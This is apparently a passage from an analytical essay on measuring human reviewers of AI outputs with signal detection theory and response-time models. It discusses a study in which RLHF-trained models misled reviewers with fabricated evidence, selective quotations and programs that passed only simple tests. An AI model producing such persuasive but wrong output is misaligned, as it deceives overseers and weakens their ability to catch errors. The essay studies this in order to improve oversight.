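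The ranking method can work, since it scored 55.6 when it ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the response times failed because they covered the whole annotation. Besides choosing, annotators rated each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was, and gave justifications. We therefore can't tell from MultiPref whether timing only the choice would help, but the results show that a developer can't simply use whatever times the annotation software recorded.

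Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, had more success with people's response times. They give a transformer (the type of network behind language models) a few of a new person's choices as examples, and it predicts that person's next choice without retraining. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can't predict correctly for every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. This limit comes from the simplified transformer, because enough varied choices would determine a person's rewards under the Bradley-Terry model.

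In simulations with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for people whose preferences differed from those in training, but slightly lowered it, from 92.5% to 90.5%, for people like those in training. Sun and colleagues also used the real choices and response times of the 42 participants in one of Li and colleagues' food datasets. Adding the times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5% with sixteen examples, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. This is evidence that response times can carry useful information about people's preferences. But choosing between snacks takes seconds and almost no reading, so it resembles the tasks the diffusion model was built for much more than comparing two long answers does.

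### When caution or reading time varies

If k is unknown but the same for every choice, every estimated reward difference is off by the same factor, and the ranking of outputs doesn't change. Li et al. and Sawarni et al. both rely on this, but it doesn't hold if k varies between choices. In the next table, the reward difference is always 0.2.

| | Preferred output chosen | Mean recorded time | Strength from choices, km | Strength from choices and times, m/k |
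|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual caution, k = 5 | 88% | 19.0 s | 1.0 | 0.040 |
| Half the caution, k = 2.5 | 73% | 5.8 s | 0.5 | 0.080 |
| Usual caution plus 30 s of reading | 88% | 49.0 s | 1.0 | 0.016 |

In the last column, halving the annotator's caution doubles the apparent strength of her preference, even though her actual preference is unchanged and she chooses wrongly by her own standards more than twice as often. A deadline, fatigue or payment per item could all lower caution in this way. A reward model trained on the ratio would then learn the largest reward differences from the least cautious judgments. If only choices are used, the same change makes the preference look half as strong.

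People also differ in how cautious they usually are. In the dataset with 42 participants, Li and colleagues' estimates of k ranged from 0.72 to 2.47. For the same reward difference, the least cautious person's preference would look about three and a half times as strong as the most cautious person's. Li and colleagues modeled each person separately, so these differences did not affect their results, but they would affect a reward model trained on everyone's choices together.

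Reading time makes preferences look weaker, especially between long outputs. Li and colleagues found that leaving non-decision time in the data made little difference, but this time averaged less than a second in all three datasets and was constant for each simulated person. Sawarni and colleagues argue that a small error in non-decision time has a second-order effect on their estimates, but their correction works when the predicted times are wrong and the recorded ones are right. If reading time isn't subtracted and inflates both, the estimate becomes the average choice divided by the inflated average time, as in the table's last row.

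Multiplying the two measures of strength, km and m/k, removes caution and gives m², whose square root is the reward difference. The result is 0.2 for both the usual and the halved caution, but only 0.12 when the time includes 30 seconds of reading. The method also requires enough choices at the same level of caution to estimate km. Li and colleagues tested an estimator of this kind and found that it performed less consistently than the simple ratio. But each simulated person had constant caution, so the test could not show the estimator's main advantage.

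ResponseRank handles stable differences between annotators by never comparing one person's times with another's. Grouping by text length also removes some of the effect of reading. But ResponseRank doesn't correct for changes within a person. If the invented annotator judges one pair at her usual caution and an equally close pair at half that caution near the end of her shift, the second choice will usually be faster and so rank as the stronger preference. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest also grouping comparisons by labeling session, which would help if caution stays fairly steady within a session. However, this would make the groups smaller and leave more comparisons with nothing to be ranked against.

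Sun and colleagues fix k at ½ for everyone, noting that they could fold any other value into the reward. That works for the choices, which depend only on km, but it doesn't correct the response times.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates k from the data, mainly from the fastest responses, which depend more on the distance to the boundary than on the drift rate. It aims to find the average preference of anonymous annotators who disagree. Suppose three quarters of annotators slightly prefer output A, with a reward difference of 0.1, and the rest strongly prefer B, with a difference of 0.4. On average B is better by 0.025, but with k = 5, annotators pick A 55% of the time. Giving faster choices more weight recovers the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice.

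Their main results assume that all annotators share the same k, although they discuss adjustments for when this is false. Without an adjustment, people who answer quickly because they are careless would count for more than people who take their time.

### Strong preferences that take time to form

Even if annotators' caution were constant and reading took no time, the drift rate might not equal the reward difference. In a review task, the drift rate also depends on how easy the relevant evidence is to find. Suppose an annotator compares two proofs and takes three minutes to find a fatal error in one. She then strongly prefers the other, but a method based on response times would treat her slow choice as a weak preference.

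Using response times does more harm when a wrong answer looks clearly better at a glance. Annotators will choose it quickly, and the reward model will learn that they strongly prefer it. Wen and colleagues' concern about training on hurried approval is more serious here because using response times would amplify the mistake. Ranking response times within one annotator doesn't help, and neither does removing caution from the estimate, since both still treat quickly accumulated evidence as a large difference in reward.

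Developers could check for this by planting errors of known severity in some outputs and testing whether annotators choose faster when the error is more serious. If choice times mostly depend on how visible the error is, developers shouldn't use them to measure preference strength. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, so most developers would have to collect their own. They should record when the annotator makes the choice, before any follow-up questions.

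## Setting review time when errors are rare

Studies of reviewers often make half of the outputs bad, because a balanced test gives the most precise estimates of d' and c. In real use, perhaps one output in twenty is bad, or fewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 62% of bad outputs and flags 10% of good ones. In a balanced study, 86% of her flags would be correct. When 5% of outputs are bad, the same rates produce about three false alarms for every bad output she catches, and only 25% of her flags are correct. Her d' is the same in both settings, but her best criterion changes with the share of outputs that are bad.

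### The best criterion

The best criterion depends on a number B, which is the odds that an output is good multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss. In the standard signal detection model, evidence that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint is exp(d'x) times as likely to come from a bad output as from a good one. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever this ratio exceeds B, so the best criterion is

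c = ln(B)/d'.

At 5% prevalence, the odds that an output is good are 19 to 1. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, B is 19, and the best c for a reviewer with a d' of 1.58 is 1.86. She would then catch 14% of the errors and flag 0.4% of the good outputs. About 95.3% of her verdicts would be correct, only slightly more than the 95% she would get by approving everything. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, B is 1 and her best c is 0.

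The table extends this to three time limits. Its d' values come from the time-accuracy curve of the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier discussion of time limits.

| Time per output | d' | Best c, equal costs | Errors caught, equal costs | Errors caught, misses 19 times as costly | Good outputs flagged, misses 19 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.98 | 3.00 | 0.6% | 69% | 31% |
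| 90 s | 1.58 | 1.86 | 14% | 79% | 21% |
| 180 s | 2.29 | 1.29 | 44% | 87% | 13% |

If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad and the reviewer has only a minute per output, she should approve almost everything, because she can rarely find enough evidence in that time to outweigh the odds that the output is good. An organization that sets a short time limit and scores reviewers on percent correct therefore rewards them for not objecting.

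People may not move their criterion as far as the formula requires. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) cites several studies in which users of automated aids shifted theirs too little. Incentives can help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards made people less likely to miss rare targets.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

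Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports a similar effect when people looked for a tool among other objects. Misses rose from 10% at 50% prevalence to 31% at 2%, while false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. By a rough calculation from these averages, d' was about 3.7 at both prevalences and c rose from 0.6 to 1.4.

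*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria were higher by 1.80 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 1.46 to 2.14. These standard deviations describe how much people differ from one another, so 1.80 is not the change in c itself. The difference in d' was only 0.13 and could be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true average shift may be smaller.

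The shift was much larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This matters for AI review, where a reviewer may wait weeks to find out whether an approved output was wrong, or never find out. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) discusses a simple categorization task in which people applied a category more broadly as its members became rare. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might similarly start flagging awkward phrasing.

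How often each kind of error occurs matters, as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who is good at catching the wrong figures she sees every day may still miss a rarer error, such as an invented court case.

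### Bias or early stopping

A reviewer may miss rare errors because she wants more evidence before objecting or because she gives up the search sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that prevalence affects both. In their model, one threshold determines how much evidence a person needs to call an item a target, and a separate "quitting threshold" determines when they stop and answer "absent". The quitting threshold is the closest equivalent in visual search to caution in the diffusion model.

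Early stopping can't fully explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had some participants search still displays and answer "absent" whenever they liked, while others watched items drift across the screen and had no "absent" response to give. They expected a smaller effect with moving items, since nobody could quit early, but it was about the same size. This result contrasts with an eye-tracking study they cite, in which 76% of misses were targets that people had never looked at, which suggests that early stopping is the main cause.

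Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people often notice the target only after pressing the wrong key out of habit. When they let people reverse their previous answer, people missed only 10% of targets at 2% prevalence, the same share as at 10% prevalence. However, participants averaged less than three seconds per display, and Fleck and Mitroff doubt that such slips explain the errors of radiologists who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The slips probably explain few errors in a 90-second review either, though an undo button is easy to add.

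Estimates of d' and c can't distinguish a shift in criterion from early stopping, because stopping early and approving also raises c, as it did for the reviewer who ran out of time while checking claims one by one. The estimates are also imprecise, since Fleck and Mitroff's false-alarm rate of 0.06% is about six false alarms in 9,800 displays.

Diffusion models can at least show what kind of bias is involved. *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2019) fitted one to judgments of white blood cells. Prevalence mainly shifted the starting point for students, but for laboratory professionals it biased the drift, meaning it changed how they interpreted the images. Diaz (2024), using a model constrained by brain recordings, also found that expectations mainly affect the rate at which evidence accumulates.

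The effect of a shifted starting point shrinks in longer decisions but the effect of a drift bias does not, so extra time might do less to correct an expert's bias than a novice's. But Trueblood tested the professionals only with targets in 50% or 90% of images, so we don't know whether the same holds when targets are rare.

### Decline over a long watch

People who monitor for rare events also tend to catch fewer of them as time passes. Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948 by having people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. Many researchers have since treated the decline as a loss of sensitivity, but *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that a falling hit rate can also come from a rising criterion.

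Suppose a reviewer starts her shift with a d' of 1.58 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and her hit rate falls from 62% to 45% by the afternoon. If her c hasn't changed, her d' must have fallen to 0.73 and her false-alarm rate must have risen to 20%. If her d' hasn't changed, her c has risen from 0.49 to 0.92 and her false-alarm rate has fallen to 4%. A break is a sensible response to a drop in d', while a rise in c may call for a reminder of the consequences of a miss.

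At 90 seconds per output, she sees about 38 good outputs an hour, so she would raise seven or eight false alarms an hour in the first case and one or two in the second. Her manager could tell the two cases apart within a few hours. Using her misses would take longer, because she sees only two bad outputs an hour. The false-alarm method works only if she starts with a fair number of false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that a rate already near zero can't fall much further, which makes the two explanations indistinguishable.

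The classic tasks also differ from review in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that they use brief signals, while a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A reviewer whose mind wanders for twenty seconds can still go back and read the output, unless she has reached a time limit.

### One hour of review

Suppose the reviewer has one hour, 5% of outputs are bad, and she keeps her false-alarm rate at 10%.

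| Time per output | Outputs reviewed | Bad outputs among them | Share of those caught | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 60 | 3 | 38% | 1.15 | 5.7 |
| 90 s | 40 | 2 | 62% | 1.23 | 3.8 |
| 180 s | 20 | 1 | 84% | 0.84 | 1.9 |

If she is sampling from a stream too large to check in full, such as a chatbot's answers, 90 seconds is the best of the three limits because she catches the most errors, with fewer false alarms than at 60 seconds. The exact limit matters little around this point. With two minutes per output, she would still catch 1.12 errors an hour and 75% of the errors in the outputs she reviewed.

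However, errors caught per hour is a poor target on its own. If she spent ten seconds on each output and flagged 10% at random, she would catch 1.8 errors an hour and raise 34 false alarms. An organization comparing very short time limits has to weigh false alarms against errors caught.

The calculation changes if she must clear every output before anyone uses it. The number of errors is then fixed, and the organization has to decide how many hours to spend finding them. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, she would catch about 31 errors in 25 hours at 90 seconds per output, or 42 in 50 hours at 180 seconds per output. The longer limit requires about 2.2 extra hours for each additional error caught. The extra time is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than 2.2 hours of her time are worth, as it easily could in a hospital.

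Both calculations assume she keeps the false-alarm rate at 10%. If she instead adopted the best criterion for equal costs, she would catch only 0.28 errors an hour at 90 seconds. That change in criterion has a far larger effect than changing the time limit from 60 to 90 seconds.

### What the remedies cost

Airports already use a version of planted errors, in which software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method with letters. In their fourth experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate for real ones from 69% to 74%. The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target they planted often, so planted errors need to resemble the errors the AI really makes. They also shouldn't be too obvious, because *Quitting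 thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* found that people gave up sooner on displays without a target when they were used to finding targets quickly.

Planted errors take time away from real outputs. If 6 of the 40 outputs in an hour are planted, the reviewer sees only 34 real ones. To catch as many real errors as before, she would have to raise her hit rate from 62% to 73%, a relative gain of 18%. The relative gain in Becker and colleagues' experiment was 8%, so planting errors at this rate might reduce the number of real errors caught in a sampled stream. Planting makes more sense when she must clear every output, or when the organization also needs the planted errors to measure her performance. In either case, someone must ensure that the planted errors never reach users.

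A field experiment by Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found another drawback. On a platform for labeling medical images, 290 people judged cells, 20% of which were abnormal. They received feedback on a third of the images, for which the answers were known. When Epping and colleagues raised the share of abnormal cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer abnormal cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

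Adding reviewers can backfire if the majority decides. Epping and colleagues found that individuals missed 51% of abnormal cells at 10% prevalence, and that a majority vote among seven people missed even more. In the example with equal costs, each reviewer catches 14% of errors. If three such reviewers make independent mistakes, a majority vote catches only 5%. Flagging an output whenever any of the three objects catches 37%, with a false-alarm rate of just 1.2%, but using three reviewers triples the reviewing time.

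Minimum review times have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Yet *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets are largely random and hard to reduce without more time and attention. Both findings can hold, because people who are made to wait don't necessarily search for longer. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that they may start later instead. Requiring reviewers to open the cited source before approving might work better than disabling the approve button for 90 seconds.

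Breaks are easier to justify. A five-minute break every hour takes up a twelfth of the reviewing time. In a sampled stream, it makes up for that lost time if it raises the hit rate from 62% to about 67% without adding false alarms. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted targets to detect when a reviewer's performance drops and she needs a break.

Giving flagged outputs a longer second review reduces false alarms efficiently. Suppose one reviewer spends 60 seconds on each output, and a second spends 180 seconds on each one the first flags. Both have a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their mistakes are independent. Both reviewers flag 1% of good outputs and 32% of errors, and the average review time is about 81 seconds per output. A single reviewer who spent 81 seconds on every output and also flagged only 1% of good ones would catch 18% of errors. However, the second reviewer never sees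 the 62% of errors that the first approves.

The same limitation applies when an AI flags cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance program. When the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 did if staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. The AI could not detect some types of error, so only the ordinary review could find them.

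## Reading and reporting time limits in oversight studies

Many studies of people who check AI outputs report accuracy and a time limit but not d' or c, though readers can sometimes recover part of the missing information. The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which included the three-minute reading task, is good practice because readers can use its published numbers to rule out some explanations but not others.

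Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it correct more often. They trained small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are long obsolete, so the study's error rates are not reliable estimates for current systems. Its findings about measuring reviewers are still useful.

### How the study scored its reviewers

Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, did the reading task. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Ground truth for the programs came from tests that people had written without a time limit, an average of 34 per problem.

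Reviewers rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so a rating of 50%, or "I'm not sure", counted as a flag. The value of c therefore reflects this rule as much as the reviewers' own caution about approving. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded a model only for choosing correct answers, and its explanations were generally so unconvincing that reviewers often chose "not sure". Each "not sure" rating of a correct answer counted as a false alarm.

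The payments also make the confidence ratings harder to interpret. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 with full confidence and $4 with 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. A reviewer with probability q of being right therefore expects 1 + 8q dollars from claiming full confidence and 2 + 2q from claiming 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever q is above one sixth, so a reviewer who only wanted money would always claim it. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities, and the same warning applies to an ROC curve built from them. Misses and false alarms paid the same, so reviewers had no financial reason to favor approval.

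Screening may have affected c as well. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial of ten answers each. They dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. An unscreened workforce might approve more bad answers.

### Recovering the missing rates

In the reading task, the miss rate (which Wen and colleagues call the "false positive rate") rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% afterward when the reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers. It rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward model was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. In the programming task, the miss rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

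In the first case, the hit rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%, so z(H) fell from 0.23 to −0.39, a drop of 0.62. If the false-alarm rate didn't change, d' fell by 0.62 and c rose by 0.31. If d' didn't change, reviewers must also have flagged fewer good answers, and c rose by 0.62.

False alarms would show which of these happened, and a reader can calculate them from three figures that studies often report: the share of outputs that are correct (p), the share that reviewers approve (A), and the share of verdicts that are wrong (E). With M as the miss rate and F as the false-alarm rate,

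A = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)M

E = pF + (1 − p)M.

The first line holds because reviewers approve the good outputs they don't flag and the bad ones they miss. The second holds because every wrong verdict is either a false alarm or a miss. Adding the two lines removes F, and subtracting the first from the second removes M, which gives

M = (A + E − p)/(2(1 − p))

F = (p + E − A)/(2p).

Suppose half of the outputs are correct, reviewers approve 60%, and 40% of their verdicts are wrong. Then M is 0.50 and F is 0.30, so d' is 0.52 and c is 0.26.

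The change in false alarms, as a share of all outputs, is (Δp + ΔE − ΔA)/2, where Δ is the change in each of the three figures. Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed, so the last column of this table assumes it stayed the same.

| Setup | Fall in z(H) | Change in error rate | Change in approval | Change in false alarms per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 0.62 | +15.6 points | +6.0 points | +4.8 |
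| Reading, general reward | 0.61 | +7.4 points | +9.4 points | −1.0 |
| Programs | 0.48 | +14.4 points | +14.3 points | 0.0 |

A shift toward approval alone fits none of the three. In the second row, for example, it would require a false-alarm rate of 35% to fall to about 16%. If half of the outputs are good, that is nine or ten fewer false alarms per 100 outputs, but the estimate is one fewer. For programs, the numbers match the scenario in which false alarms stay the same, so d' fell by about 0.48 and c rose by about 0.24.

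In the first row, false alarms seem to have risen after training. If about half of the answers were correct, reviewers flagged roughly ten percentage points more of the correct ones. That would have raised z(F) by about 0.25, so d' would have fallen by nearly 0.9 and c would have risen by only about 0.2.

Sensitivity in that setup may even have been negative, meaning that reviewers flagged good answers more often than bad ones. After training, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong. A reviewer with a d' of zero has an error rate between p and 1 − p, where p is the share of answers that are correct, and the exact rate depends on how often she approves. If p was between 41.5% and 58.5%, her error rate could not exceed 58.5%, so the observed rate implies a d' of zero or less.

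These calculations are rough. With one verdict for each of the 250 questions, the changes in false alarms have standard errors of three or four per 100 outputs, so the rise of 4.8 could be due to chance. The fall of 0.62 in z(H) has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.0 if about 100 questions contributed to it. But a fall in sensitivity explains the three results together much better than a change in bias alone does.

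Combining the published figures can also give wrong results, because the miss rates cover only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, while A, p and E describe all the questions. Restricting the miss rates this way makes the comparison between models fairer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put correctness in the general-reward setup at about 52% before training and 50% after. Together with the published miss and error rates, those values imply that approval rose by 16 points. The reported rise is 9.4 points, so the miss rate for the shared questions evidently differs from the miss rate for all questions.

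### What the effort check rules out

Wen and colleagues measured time and testing effort to check whether reviewers missed more errors after RLHF because they tried less hard. In the reading task, reviewers used the full three minutes on average for both models. In the programming task, they spent 558 of the 600 seconds allowed on the trained model's output and 540 on the original's. They also wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs.

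This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that reviewers gave up sooner on the trained model's outputs. The decline was also widespread, with error rates rising for 71% of reviewers in the task-specific setup, 76% in the general one and 90% for programs.

The check can't show that the reviewers had gathered as much evidence as they wanted. When nearly everyone works until the limit, their times are censored and their caution can't be estimated. Without the limit, they might have spent four minutes on an answer from the original model and eight on one from the trained model, instead of three on each. In that case, the trained model would have caused more misses partly because its answers needed more time to review.

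Reviewers can also divide their time differently even when their total times are equal. The trained model often supported wrong answers with fabricated evidence or selective quotations from the passage. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a convincing argument has one minute left for the passage. If the argument contradicts itself, as some of the original model's did, the reviewer may notice within twenty seconds and have more time to read. Researchers could check for this difference using logs of when reviewers scrolled or searched the passage.

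More time would probably help reviewers in the reading task more than it would help the programmers. With fifteen minutes, a reader could finish the whole passage. The programmers relied heavily on simple tests, and the programming model was rewarded during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. One of its wrong programs passed all four tests that its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Another ten minutes of similar tests might have made that reviewer more confident but no more accurate.

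An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same outputs with time limits of three, eight and twenty minutes. If the difference in d' between the two models shrinks as the limit grows, the trained model mainly makes errors that take longer to find. If the difference stays the same, it makes errors that reviewers can't recognize even with plenty of time.

### A dispute about the training

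Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore do little more than guess and argue persuasively, and the reward model could not check its answers because it never saw the story.

They then repeated the general-reward experiment with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy but can't be the only reason for the original result.

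In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long texts is common in training software. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. This treats having little time as the same as having no document. But a reviewer with three minutes can still search the document for a quotation and find that it was fabricated, so a reward model without the passage imitates her poorly.

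The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It affects the findings about reviewers' performance less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Reviewers with three minutes and the full passage still approved most of the wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive.

### When reviewers have twenty minutes

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave reviewers much longer. They asked 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without AI. They reported their confidence before seeing the answer, after seeing it, and after the research.

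Accuracy was 74% in the control group and 73% in a group that also received AI-written research suggestions. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. The suggestions may have used up time without helping much. Each question came with six, which left just over three minutes per suggestion. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

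An accuracy of 74% is not enough to determine how many errors people caught. If they approved 80% of the answers, the formulas above give a hit rate of 38%, a false-alarm rate of 14% and a d' of about 0.8. If they approved 95%, the hit rate is only 8%, the false-alarm rate is 4% and d' is about 0.35. People would be of some use as overseers in the first case but almost useless in the second. Recchia and colleagues published their data, so an analyst could calculate the actual rates.

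After doing research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. In signal detection terms, the research probably made them somewhat better at telling good answers from bad and more inclined to approve. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Reviewers can legitimately become more confident in an answer when they search for errors and find none. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing, the answer has an 83% chance of being right. But averaged across all the wrong answers, a well-calibrated reviewer's confidence, measured in log odds, should fall, because the searches that expose an error lower it so much. In the experiment it rose,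 which is evidence that participants gave too much weight to agreement or to a fruitless search. This evidence rests on only twelve wrong answers, however, and the available sources may have been unusually misleading for some of them.

Everyone had about the same research time, so the experiment can't show how much more twenty minutes helped than three would have. But it shows that a long limit doesn't guarantee good oversight when reviewers lack the expertise to recognize what they find.

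Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. People presumably ask more about questions they find hard, so this difference doesn't show that talking longer caused the errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would not catch a model's errors on questions the person can't answer. It also wouldn't have worked in the study's other task, which used long stories and a five-minute limit. In that task, the number of turns had no clear relationship with accuracy.

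### Debates with and without a limit

In debate experiments, a person judges arguments for opposing answers, often made by AI systems. Wen and colleagues cite *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues, as a precedent for their three-minute limit. Debate did help in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, whose judges Wen and colleagues describe as working without time constraints. That study compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

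The debaters and comparison conditions differed between these studies, as well as the time limits, so the results don't establish that debate works if judges have enough time. An experiment that randomly assigned judges to different time limits for the same debates could isolate the effect of time. It should include a condition in which judges simply see the model's preferred answer, because Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with such advice from a leading model.

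The forum proposal to score debate judges with signal detection theory would have them rate the truth of each claim as well as choose a winner. Each debate would then provide many verdicts, which helps when a debate takes half an hour, although a judge's verdicts within a debate would not be independent. The software could also record a time for each claim, which would be much closer to the time of a single decision than the time for the whole debate.

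### Time rules in recent evaluations

Researchers who use people to evaluate AI work often set a generous time limit and report the average or median time. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had evaluators decide whether a client would accept an AI's work on a freelance project. They asked them to spend at most 20 minutes on this decision and at most 30 minutes comparing the work of two AIs. They based these limits on preliminary testing and expect more complex work to take longer to evaluate.

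In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written legal work, either by scoring it against a list of criteria or by choosing the better of two documents. They encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each assessment. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, and the paper reports each student's median time.

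| Task | Time rule | Time used | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on long passages | 3 min limit | 3 min (mean) | 100% |
| Programs | 10 min limit | 9.0–9.3 min (mean) | 90–93% |
| Freelance work, accept or reject | 20 min requested | 11.4 min (mean) | 57% |
| Freelance work, comparison | 30 min requested | 17.4 min (mean) | 58% |
| Legal work, scoring by criteria | 20 min encouraged | 4.7 min (median) | 24% |
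| Legal work, comparison | 20 min encouraged | 1.9 min (median) | 10% |
| Story pairs | Own pace, timer capped at 10 min | 1.8–7.0 min (medians by person) | 18–70% of cap |

The researchers largely determined how long people took in the first two rows. In the legal comparisons, the lawyers largely decided for themselves, so raising the limit to 40 minutes would probably change nothing. They were 67% accurate at choosing the document designed to be better, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.6, so they had plenty of room to improve. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with document length, and suggest that their speed may partly come from shortcuts such as favoring longer documents. Paying some lawyers more for accuracy would help show whether they stopped too early.

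The fastest student in the story experiment took a median of 108 seconds per pair. Reading two stories of about 500 words each would take roughly 250 seconds at four words a second, and the student also had to answer six questions. The researchers kept these judgments because the student was an English major who read a lot and worked at a steady pace, and because removing them changed the overall preference rates by less than two percentage points. Those checks are reasonable, but someone who skimmed every story would also work at a steady pace. Accuracy can't show whether the student read the stories in full, because the stories have no correct ranking.

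Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for ground truth when nearly all outputs are bad. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a project, but even the best AI agent at the time met the standard on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each independently accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The study's evaluators may have been very good, but this can't be established from their agreement rate.

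### What to report

The following would let other researchers calculate the measures that apply and judge whether a result is relevant to their own setting.

- The time limit, the reason for it, and how the software enforced it. Pilot times are a better reason than precedent, because an earlier study's three minutes may have applied to much shorter material. Readers also need to know whether people could submit early and how the analysis treated late or missing verdicts. An average equal to the limit could mean that the task was hard or that the software kept everyone waiting.

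- The length of the material, including both the AI's output and any sources. Dividing the time limit by a typical reading time makes studies easier to compare. For searches, researchers should also report how much of the material is relevant. Islam and Song (2026), in *PlaylistEval*, built questions about collections of roughly 100 hours of video, but the evidence for each answer takes up only about 2 to 15 minutes. A reviewer who receives links to those minutes has a completely different task from one who has to find them.

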